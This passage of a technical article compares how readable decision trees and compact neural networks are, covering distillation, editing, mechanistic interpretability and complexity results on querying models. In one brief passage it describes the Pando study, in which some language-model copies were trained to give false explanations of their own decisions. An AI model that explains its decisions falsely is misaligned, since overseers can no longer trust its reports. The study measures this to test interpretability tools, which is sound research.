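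The researchers then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples so that the tree would misclassify every one. The network's accuracy did not change, because the network could use other bytes. Its score fell from 0.955 to 0.398 only after they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly revealed one of the network's shortcuts, but there were many others, so an engineer who fixed the data for those three bytes would not have solved the problem.

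The Heartbleed case supports the same conclusion. The new attacks still produced the long server replies that the tree tested for, so the tree would apparently have caught attacks that the forest missed. Pruning can make a tree differ even more from the model it explains. For a third model, which detects unusual traffic, cutting the tree to three branches reduced its fidelity (how closely the tree's numerical outputs followed the model's) from 0.99 to 0.94.

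Distillation also depends partly on chance. When Jacobs and colleagues repeated it 50 times for the Heartbleed model, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others in only about 80% of cases. Trustee therefore builds several trees and keeps the one that agrees best with the rest. But a user who wants to see more branches has to run the tool again, and the new tree may differ from the one they have already read.

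### Correcting a fault

Once an engineer has found a faulty leaf, correcting it is easy. An and colleagues changed the setting in each of the 88 faulty leaves to the middle of the comfort range, which left every other leaf unchanged. The correction was crude because it ignored the risk of overshooting the target, but it ensured that cold rooms would get heat. Even so, changing the decision in one state can affect which states the building reaches later.

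Changing one weight in a network affects more cases. In the single unit for the eleven alarms, raising the weight of alarm 7 from 1 to 2 changes the output for 210 of the 2,048 patterns, those in which alarm 7 and exactly four others are on. If the engineer wants only one exception, a shutdown when alarms 1 to 5 are on and the rest are off, a tree that tests the alarms in order needs one changed leaf, while the network needs the weights of alarms 1 to 5 raised to 1.1 and the constant changed to −5.45. The unit then gives the right answer for every pattern, but a reader can no longer work out the output just by counting the alarms that are on.

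Changes to the general rule are easier to make in the network. To require seven alarms for a shutdown instead of six, an engineer changes the constant from −5 to −6. In the tree, the engineer has to change all 462 shutdown leaves and add further tests at 210 of them. The tree is therefore better for local exceptions, and the network is better for changes that apply everywhere, at least when the network's weights have a clear meaning. In a trained network with hidden units, an engineer may not be able to find any weight that corresponds to the intended change.

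Operators can also change more than one leaf without retraining the whole tree. The 2021 version of dtControl lets users select part of a tree, retrain it with different settings and put it back. Ashok and colleagues suggest starting with a very small tree that takes one safe action in each state, then retraining the important parts to allow more actions and perform better. The audit then only has to cover the part that changed. None of these edits helps if the tree is only a copy of a network that still runs the system.

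### Language models as readers

A language model can read a tree much faster than a person can and explain it in ordinary sentences. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) tested such explanations on trees that detect attacks on computer networks. Human evaluators rated the explanations highly for readability, quality and use of background knowledge. Because people could rate a fluent but wrong explanation highly, the researchers also used automatically generated quiz questions to test whether the evaluators had understood the tree.

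The explanations got worse as the trees got deeper, because the language model had to read a longer description. Today's language models are far more capable than those of 2023, so the decline probably starts at a greater depth now. But the result is still a reason for caution about huge trees, which most need a summary.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled the policy of a simulated search-and-rescue agent into a decision tree. They then gave a language model only the path for the current state and had it explain the agent's action. Another language model ranked the explanations, an expert compared them with the agent's known strategy, and 29 people used them to predict the agent's next action.

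The path made a large difference in ambiguous cases. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, although a reader would expect them to clear it straight away. In 20 states that fitted both strategies, the expert found that 90% of the explanations based on a path identified the right strategy. None of the explanations did so when the language model instead saw examples of the agent's behaviour, or only the current situation. Without the path, the model assumed that the agent would clear rubble straight away.

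Participants' odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were also about four times as high with these explanations as with no explanation, and about 18 times as high as with a plain written version of the path. They did about as well as with explanations by a human expert. A bare path may therefore be of little use to a layperson, even though it contains the exact rule.

However, participants could not reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent such errors instead of relying on users to notice them. An operator who reads a summary because the tree is too long to check is even less able to notice errors than these participants, who had only one decision to consider.

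Some summaries allow a stricter check. If a language model's summary is that the plant shuts down whenever six or more alarms are on, a program can check this against all 924 leaves and list any exceptions. No one can check whether the controller "acts cautiously when pressure is high" until someone defines "cautiously" and "high". Engineers could therefore ask for summaries written as exact rules, have a program test each rule against the whole tree, and read only the leaves that break one.

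## How much can tools reveal about a compact network?

The alarm network is easy to read because a person wrote its weights. Training would be unlikely to produce eleven weights equal to 1. Suppose a learned unit has weights that range from 3.312 to 3.96 and a constant of −19.8. A reader would not guess a rule about six alarms from these numbers, but a short calculation can determine whether the unit follows that rule exactly.

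### Checking uneven weights

Only the ratios between the numbers affect whether the output is positive, so an engineer can divide them all by 3.6. In this example, the weights become

0.92, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.10,

and the unit orders a shutdown when the weights of the alarms that are on add up to more than 5.5. This means "at least six alarms" exactly when two conditions hold:

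1. The six smallest weights add up to more than the threshold.
2. The five largest weights do not.

The first condition covers every pattern that should cause a shutdown, since any other six alarms have at least as large a sum and further alarms only add to it. The second covers every pattern that should not, since no set of five or fewer alarms can have a larger sum than the five largest. Here the two sums are 5.79 and 5.28, so the engineer has confirmed with nine additions that the unit gives the right answer for all 2,048 patterns.

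The check also finds faults that other methods can easily miss. If the largest weight were 1.33 instead of 1.10, the five largest weights would add up to 5.51, and the unit would shut the plant down for that one set of five alarms. A thousand random tests would have only a 39% chance of revealing the error, the same as for a fault in one of the tree's narrowest leaves. The check finds it at once and identifies the five alarms involved. It also catches a unit that ignores an alarm, which no single leaf of a tree can reveal. If one weight is zero, the six smallest weights add up to no more than the five largest, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

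But the engineer needs to know which rule to check. Nearly equal weights strongly suggest that a unit counts its inputs, while weights such as 0.3, 4.1 and −2.2 don't suggest any rule that simple. The check also applies only to a single unit. In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of a weight depends on which units are active, so a reader usually has to start with one input at a time.

### The formula for one input

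Suppose a controller sets a valve from a temperature x and a pressure y, both rescaled to run from 0 to 10. It has three ReLU units,

h₁ = max(0, x − y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x + 2y − 6)

h₃ = max(0, 4 − x),

and the valve setting is 2h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ + 1. For a temperature of 5 and a pressure of 2, the sums inside the three units are 2, 3 and −1. The first two units are therefore active, and the third outputs zero. Substituting the active sums into the last formula gives

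2(x − y − 1) − (x + 2y − 6) + 1 = x − 4y + 5,

which equals 2 for this input. The formula holds as long as the same units stay active, that is, for every input with

x − y > 1, x + 2y > 6 and x ≥ 4.

For a ReLU network of any depth, software can produce a counterpart of a tree path by working through the layers in order. The result is a list of conditions and an output, and it is exact for every input that meets the conditions.

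The formula is more informative than a path through the tree in one respect. A leaf usually gives a fixed output, while the formula shows that a small rise in pressure lowers the setting by four times as much, so an operator can see from it what will happen if the pressure drifts.

Still, the formula is harder to read than a list of thresholds. The coefficient of −4 appears nowhere in the network, because it combines the effects of two units. The formula is also valid only under these conditions. At a temperature of 1 and a pressure of 1, only the third unit is active, and the formula becomes 13 − 3x. A rise in temperature then lowers the setting instead of raising it, and pressure has no effect.

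The conditions are hard to understand because each can involve every input. Software could simplify them by changing one input at a time. With the pressure fixed at 2, the first formula holds for any temperature from 4 upwards, and with the temperature fixed at 5, it holds for pressures between 0.5 and 4. These limits look like the tests on a tree path, but each applies only while the other input stays at its fixed value. A temperature of 4 and a pressure of 4 are each within their limits, but together they break the first condition.

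The amount of reading also grows quickly. For a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units, the conditions for a single input can contain 6,400 weights, although software can remove conditions that follow from the others. A decision tree path with ten tests contains ten variables and ten thresholds. The 16-unit network with four inputs can have up to 2,517 regions, and reading that many at two minutes each would take about 84 hours. Tools that explain a network therefore have to find some pattern that spans many regions.

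### Recovering an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. They propose an explanation and test it by intervening in the network, for example by switching off a unit (ablation) or inserting a value recorded while the network was processing a different input. A correct explanation should predict how the output changes. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that such tests make an explanation falsifiable. The tests matter because an explanation that sounds convincing may have nothing to do with how the network works.

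Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave a well-known early example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The main network was a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 512 ReLU units. It had over 200,000 weights, making it much larger than the controllers discussed so far.

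For this task, a tree that compares one of the two numbers with a threshold at each step needs as many leaves as a lookup table has entries, which is 113² = 12,769. Raising either number by 1 always changes the answer, so no leaf can cover two neighbouring inputs.

The network used a more general method. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It did this for five different frequencies k, which determine how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The score for a possible answer c was approximately a weighted sum of the terms

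cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would also score 0.998. The five frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding them makes the right one stand out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its error measure by 70%. Simple formulas, each using one frequency, described 433 of the 512 units well. Replacing those units' outputs with the formulas raised the error measure by 3% and did not change the share of correct answers. The formulas fitted the other 79 units less well, so the explanation of the overall algorithm was more complete than the explanation of the individual units.

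This is a strong case for the network, since a short formula explains what would otherwise fill a table of 12,769 entries. But Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and a reader needs trigonometry to follow the result. They also knew exactly what task the network performed, whereas an engineer investigating a controller often has no complete description of what it should do.

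An explanation of one network may not apply to its replacement after retraining. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on the same task, describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. A retrained decision tree can also have completely different branches.

How orderly the weights look can also depend on which mathematical transform a researcher applies to them. Networks that multiply had seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a messier method than in networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been using a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out.

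The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. For example, 3² and 3³ leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does. The weights became readable once someone knew what to look for. A network that looks opaque may therefore have a simple explanation that nobody has found, but that doesn't help an operator who needs one now.

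### Neurons in compact controllers

Few controllers have a task that reduces to simple arithmetic. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, describes a policy that steers a car with only 19 control neurons. A separate network processed the camera images first, so the 19 neurons were not the whole model. Understanding all 19 would not explain how the system recognised the edge of the road.

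In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied this design and five others of similar size. They ran each policy and recorded the system's state and individual neurons' outputs at each step. They then trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its output from the state. Each path in the tree describes a kind of situation, such as "the pendulum is to the right and swinging clockwise", and the leaf at the end of the path gives the neuron's typical output there.

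These trees were very small. For a simulated two-legged running robot, the trees for the Lechner design averaged 3.9 paths per neuron, with about two conditions per path, compared with 5.6 to 6 paths per neuron for the other designs. One neuron's activity followed the rhythm of the robot's steps, and another was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forwards. Wang and colleagues suggest watching such neurons for signs of failure.

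For the pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, a single picture can also show a neuron's response to every state. The driving task has more variables, so the picture for that task shows only the car's heading and distance from the centre of the lane.

The descriptions are approximate. In the running robot's best network, a neuron's output still typically varied by about a tenth of its range among states on the same path. The trees can use only the variables that the researchers chose in advance, and they describe one moment at a time, although several of the networks have memory. Describing each neuron separately also does not explain how the neurons' outputs combine into an action.

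Wang and colleagues judged readability by counting paths, conditions and new concepts, following Lage and colleagues. Those measures came from experiments with short rule sets, so they are only a rough guide to how well an engineer would understand a robot. Wang and colleagues used trees to explain the network, which gives the reader a small tree for each neuron instead of one huge tree for the whole policy.

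Policies that work from images are harder to describe. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) explain networks that play Atari games. For Ms. Pac-Man, a network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers. Qian and Zhao calculate how much each number influences the chosen action, find 36 points on the boundaries between actions, and fit trees and linear formulas to those points.

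The first test in one of Qian and Zhao's trees checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Anyone can answer this, but the tree doesn't show what feature 12 has to do with ghosts or pellets, so it fails Lipton's requirement of decomposability despite its readable format. Qian and Zhao report that their method improves people's understanding of the agent, and one task in their study was to work out the agent's action by hand from the tree or formula. As with Friedler and colleagues' worksheets, a person can do this correctly without learning the policy's goal.

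### Training a network to be readable

These researchers all analysed networks trained only to perform well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the training. They trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, so it was easier to trace what affected it.

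They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, called a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another outputs a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single mark. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits with two tests. The network still performed the task when they fixed all units outside the circuit at their average output, but its performance was severely damaged when they removed only the circuit.

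A second circuit, which determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, allowed a more demanding test. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so the average shrinks as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 symbols but 0.01 among 200. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

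Reading the mechanism revealed a fault that the original test cases had missed, which is close to what an engineer wants from a transparent controller. A tree might have made the fault harder to find. If each leaf covered only certain list lengths, the wrong answers for long lists could have looked like separate faults, even though they all came from taking an average.

However, Gao and colleagues needed about one working day to explain each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. At the rate assumed for the alarm tree, an engineer could read all 924 leaves in the time needed to explain about four such circuits. Each circuit also explains only one narrow behaviour of a model that has many. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. That rules out the method for the largest models, though it might be acceptable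 for a valve controller with a few dozen units.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This result comes closer to Lipton's decomposability than most results about networks.

Interventions can mislead. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single change to a language model's internal values that made the model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied the change. A researcher who had tried only one strength could have concluded that the change stood for one task. An engineer who tests a controller by altering a unit should therefore try a range of values, including those that occur in emergencies.

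### What single neurons do in large models

Recent findings have weakened the view, held by many researchers, that individual neurons in language models are usually unreadable because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If this were true of small controllers too, a low number of units would be misleading, since each unit could serve several functions. However, the recent findings come from language models, not controllers.

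In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job, if positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks, and the estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final list of what it detects might think the items were unrelated.

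Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong outputs with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those outputs could repair. The descriptions are useful but omit something the model uses.

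The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name John in response to both a password-cracking program and a question about the Bible, where the answers are "John the Ripper" and the Gospel of John. The pairing seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates the neuron. The researchers found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

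A model can be hard to read even if each of its neurons is readable, because there may be too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs for each word or word fragment to keep its error measure from rising more than 2.9%. The smallest model in one family needed about 14,000, and the largest about 286,000. In Lipton's terms, a model like this could be largely decomposable and still be impossible for a person to simulate.

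A tree with thousands of simple tests has the same weakness, so these results put large networks closer to large trees in transparency than the usual ranking does. They also strengthen the case for compact controllers, because a person could read a description of every neuron. But a controller with 19 neurons is less able to represent each concept with a separate neuron than a language model with hundreds of thousands, so the 90% figure may not apply to it.

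### Looking for a known tree

It is hard to judge an explanation when nobody knows the right answer, so Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained language models to answer according to known decision trees and then checked whether interpretability tools could help recover the trees. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model. Each case had ten labelled values, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each copy learned to answer yes or no according to a random tree one to four tests deep.

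Some copies also learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain them. An AI system tried to work out a copy's rule from ten cases with the copy's answers and the output of one tool. A second system applied the proposed rule to the remaining cases. The score was the share of the copy's answers that the second system predicted correctly.

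For copies with no training in explanation, the results were as follows:

| Information besides the ten answers | One level | Four levels | Average over all depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
| Gradients | 96.6% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Relevance patching | 96.6% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3% | 57.2% | 73.3% |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In a ReLU network, it consists of the coefficients in the formula for the current linear region, such as 1 and −4 in the valve example. Relevance patching is a related way to score each input's influence. These two methods improved predictions by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The other tools, including some designed to expose a network's internal concepts, gave no reliable benefit.

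Asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool when the copies had been trained to explain themselves truthfully, with 81.8% of predictions correct. Asking copies trained to give false explanations lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the score with no extra information. The operator of a plant controller usually cannot ask it anything, so the copies without explanations are the closest comparison.

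Zhong and colleagues also found why most of the tools failed. Their scores mainly reflected which values were present in the input, whereas gradients reflected which values the decision depended on. For copies with no training in explanation, relevance patching raised the AI system's score for naming the variables in the rule by 16.8 percentage points, but raised its score for predicting the answers by only 4.7. The system could often identify colour and horsepower as relevant without finding the exact thresholds.

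A tree with four levels has only 16 leaves. Anyone with a printout of it could predict every answer that follows the rule, but the best tool in the table raised the score to 60.8%, when guessing would get about half right. This is strong evidence that a readable rule can be very hard to recover from a large network. It is weaker evidence about compact networks, since two billion parameters leave far more places to search than a few dozen. Ten cases are also too few to determine 15 thresholds, and an engineer could usually run many more tests on a controller.

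The researchers then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. After 78 experiments, the agent had improved on relevance patching by only another one or two percentage points.

### Who could use these tools?

An operator could check the uneven alarm weights in a spreadsheet, given the two conditions and the threshold. Software could show the current linear formula next to the valve and warn when an input approaches the limit of the region where that formula applies. The operator would need some training to understand that these limits can depend on several readings together, but would not need to know what a ReLU unit is.

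Recovering an algorithm requires a reader with specialist knowledge. Nanda and colleagues had to recognise trigonometric patterns in the weights, and Gao and colleagues needed a day for each circuit even though they had designed the training method. AI agents are taking over some of this work, and they wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. But an operator who receives such a description still has to trust whoever tested it.

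Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more attention to uses such as catching unwanted behaviour as it happens. This shift concerns very large models, however, and fully explaining a 19-neuron controller is a much more modest goal.

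The same approach could still suit a compact controller. An operator can benefit from a warning based on the neuron that becomes active before a walking robot falls, even without a full account of the robot's policy. The specialist who found that neuron would have to test the warning on falls not used to find it, and repeat the analysis whenever someone retrains the network.

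## Which model can a computer answer questions about more easily?

An operator can check a controller without reading it if software can answer exact questions about it, such as whether the plant could ever keep running with six alarms on. The operator has to understand the question and trust the software, but the model itself can be long or tangled. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) based a formal comparison on this idea in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call trees more interpretable than networks for a given question if answering it falls in an easier complexity class for trees.

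### Four questions

Barceló and colleagues study models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. For the alarm plant, their four questions are:

- **Smallest change:** How few alarms would have to switch on or off to change the controller's decision?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of current readings that settles the decision, whatever the other alarms do?
- **Checking a reason:** Does a particular set of readings settle the decision?
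- **Counting:** Given the readings of some alarms, how many patterns of the others lead to a shutdown? With alarms 1 to 3 on, for example, 219 of the 256 patterns of the other eight do.

The difficulty of each question depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
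| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The labels describe how computing time grows with the size of the model:

- *Polynomial* means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square.
- *NP-complete* means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial method that always finds one.
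- *coNP-complete* means that one counterexample quickly proves the answer is no, but nobody knows a polynomial method that always confirms a yes.
- *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* is harder still. Here, even checking a proposed solution is a coNP-complete task.
- *#P-complete* means that the computer has to count all the solutions instead of finding one, which computer scientists believe is harder than any of the other tasks.

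A computer can answer all four questions more easily for trees than for networks with hidden layers, which supports the common ranking. But the results are mixed when trees are compared with a single unit. To find the smallest sufficient reason for a unit's decision, software can sort the readings by how strongly each supports that decision, then take them from the top until the decision is settled. For a tree, it may have to search through a vast number of possible sets of readings.

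Counting is harder for the single unit, because many combinations of weights can pass the threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the alarm unit, and that a computer can always approximate the count efficiently.

Networks with hidden layers are hard because they can imitate any logical formula. The unit max(0, 1 − x) outputs the opposite of a yes-or-no input, and

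max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

outputs 1 only if all n inputs are 1. An engineer can build any formula from these two units, so a method that worked quickly for every network would also work quickly for every formula. A few layers are enough for this. Barceló and colleagues also give evidence that depth matters. Under a further unproved assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

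### Finding the smallest change in a tree

The smallest change is easy to find in a tree because software can work upwards from the leaves and visit each node once. It gives a leaf the value 0 if its output differs from the current one, and infinity if it is the same. For a node u that tests a yes-or-no variable, it then calculates

change(u) = min(a + change(no branch), b + change(yes branch)).

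Here a is 0 if the current input takes the "no" branch and 1 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for the "yes" branch. The value at the top of the tree is the answer.

In the message tree, for example, a long follow-up from an unknown author leads to "skip", so the "read" leaves get 0 and the "skip" leaves get infinity. At the author test, changing the author to a known one adds 1 and leads to "read", so the value is 1. At the thread test, the current branch leads to the author test, which has a value of 1, and switching to a new thread also adds 1, so the value is again 1. At the length test, the current branch leads only to "skip", while switching to a short message adds 1 and leads to the thread test, so the value is 2. At least two things would have to change before the tree predicted "read".

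This formula works because no path tests the same yes-or-no variable twice. A tree with numeric thresholds may test a variable such as temperature several times on one path, but software can still check the leaves one by one, as it does to list contrastive explanations, and pick the shortest list.

Checking a reason and counting are also easy with a tree, because every input reaches exactly one leaf. To check a reason, software looks for a reachable leaf with a different output, as it does when it removes redundant tests from a path. To count shutdowns, software adds up the number of patterns that reach each shutdown leaf, and no pattern is counted twice.

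### Large trees and small networks

These results do not show whether a computer can answer questions about a large tree more easily than about a small network, because they describe how computing time grows with each model's own size. If the tree is far larger than the network, questions about it may take longer to answer even if computing time grows more slowly with size for trees.

Parity on 30 bits is an extreme example. The tree has 2³⁰ leaves, about 1.07 billion, while the network needs 30 hidden units. Because the tree has one leaf for every possible input, checking all its leaves involves as many cases as running the network on every input, so the tree's easier complexity class doesn't reduce the number of cases here.

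Merging identical branches can restore the decision tree's advantage. The results of Barceló and colleagues also cover decision diagrams, where branches can rejoin, as long as no path tests a variable twice. The diagram for 30-bit parity has only 59 tests, and the alarm diagram has 36. For either diagram, software can find the smallest input change that alters the output almost instantly.

Exhaustive search may be practical for a small network, even though the general problem is hard. A network with 20 ReLU units has at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of active and inactive units. For each combination, the network is a single linear formula, and standard software can quickly check whether any input that produces that combination gives a forbidden output. At one millisecond per combination, the search would take about 17 minutes. If the units form one hidden layer with four inputs, at most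 6,196 of the combinations can occur, and checking only those would take about six seconds.

The number of inputs and layers matters too. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an upper limit on the number of regions that grows in proportion to

n^(hidden layers × inputs),

where n is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. With four inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the number of units multiplies this limit by 16. With 100 inputs, the same doubling multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰. Small controllers that read a few sensors are therefore much easier to search than networks that read images.

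This search assumes that inputs can take any value in a range. With yes-or-no inputs, the software might find a solution in which an alarm is half on, which is impossible. Excluding such solutions can make even a tiny network hard to question. Let s be a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs with whole-number weights, and let T be a whole number. Then the output of

1 − max(0, s − T) − max(0, T − s)

is positive only if s is exactly T. Asking whether any input makes this two-unit network's output positive means asking whether some of the weights add up to exactly T. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, use the same problem to prove that questions about just two linear models that vote together can already be hard.

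Questions about a network with few units can therefore still be hard for a computer to answer. But the hard cases require many inputs and weights with many digits. With eleven alarms, a computer can try all 2,048 patterns.

### Questions about the whole model

Most of these questions start from one decision, but an engineer may also want to know which sensors the controller uses at all. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values determine the output in every case, so the engineer could disconnect the other sensors without changing any decision.

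The difficulty of finding the smallest such set compares with the earlier question as follows:

| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest reason for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Single unit | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Network with hidden layers | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and for networks with hidden layers, the question about all decisions is easier than the question about one decision. This is because one decision can have many sufficient reasons, such as the 84 for a shutdown with nine alarms on, while a model has only one minimal set of inputs that it depends on. Software can find this set by checking each input once, in any order, and keeping it only if changing it alone would alter the output in some case.

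For a tree, the software compares pairs of leaves with different outputs. If the same values of the inputs in the proposed set can lead to both leaves in a pair, the set is not sufficient to determine the output. The alarm tree has 462 × 462 = 213,444 such pairs, which a computer can compare in a fraction of a second.

Even the aircraft tree, with 456,929 paths, has only about 10¹¹ pairs of paths, which a computer could process in less than two minutes at a billion pairs per second. Size is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a computer than for a person who has to read every branch. But a polynomial method can still be too slow, since a tree with 2³⁰ leaves would take about 18 years at the same speed.

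The single unit does worse on this question because a weight can be irrelevant without being zero. Consider

max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₃ + x₄ − 15).

The output is positive whenever at least two of the first three inputs are on. The fourth input changes the size of a positive output, but never whether the output is positive. With four inputs, a reader can see this by trying a few combinations. With many uneven weights, finding out whether a small weight ever affects whether the output is positive can be as hard as the subset-sum problem. Bassan and colleagues show that adding hidden layers does not move this question into a harder complexity class.

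A complete list of relevant sensors is useful, but it is far from enough to understand the whole model. Someone can know that the shutdown depends on all eleven alarms without knowing that the controller shuts the plant down when six are on.

### When trees lose the advantage

Engineers often combine many trees into an ensemble, such as a random forest. A computer can easily answer questions about each tree on its own, but Bassan and colleagues found in 2025 that all four questions are as hard for ensembles of trees as for networks with hidden layers. For example, checking a reason becomes coNP-complete and counting becomes #P-complete.

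The result of a tree ensemble depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. An ensemble of k trees with m leaves each has up to mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a billion combinations, while 300 trees with ten leaves each have the same 3,000 leaves in total but up to 10³⁰⁰ combinations.

The questions therefore remain hard even when every tree in the ensemble has a small fixed size. If the number of trees is fixed, however, a computer can find the smallest change, check a reason or count in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to question than many shallow ones. This is a good argument for a single large tree, which may be too long to read but which software can question more easily than a forest of small trees.

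A single tree can also lose its advantage if the questions exclude unrealistic inputs, such as a very hot boiler with almost no pressure. One way to exclude them is to train a second model to recognise realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that if this second model is a neural network, a question that was easy for the tree can become NP-hard. The software then has to reason about the network as well as the tree. If a second tree can recognise the realistic inputs instead, an engineer can efficiently combine the two trees into one model and avoid the problem.

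### What the hardness results assume

These hardness results all assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Results that separate the harder classes from one another need similar assumptions.

NP-hardness also leaves open how much more than polynomial time a problem needs. To answer this, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for n variables.

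OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an AI-generated proof. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

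Claims that answering questions about networks must take exponential time therefore lose their support if they relied on ETH. The classifications by Barceló and colleagues, and those in both papers by Bassan and colleagues, rely instead on P ≠ NP and related assumptions, which the refutation of ETH doesn't settle. The results on the sizes of the smallest trees for parity and for the alarms don't depend on any such assumption.

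Froese and colleagues did rely on ETH when they argued that checking a network's linear regions one by one is essentially the fastest possible method for several verification problems. Their claim may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, the failure of an assumption does not make its consequences false, but it now needs a different justification. They also showed, using another standard assumption instead of ETH, that the exponent on the network's size in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

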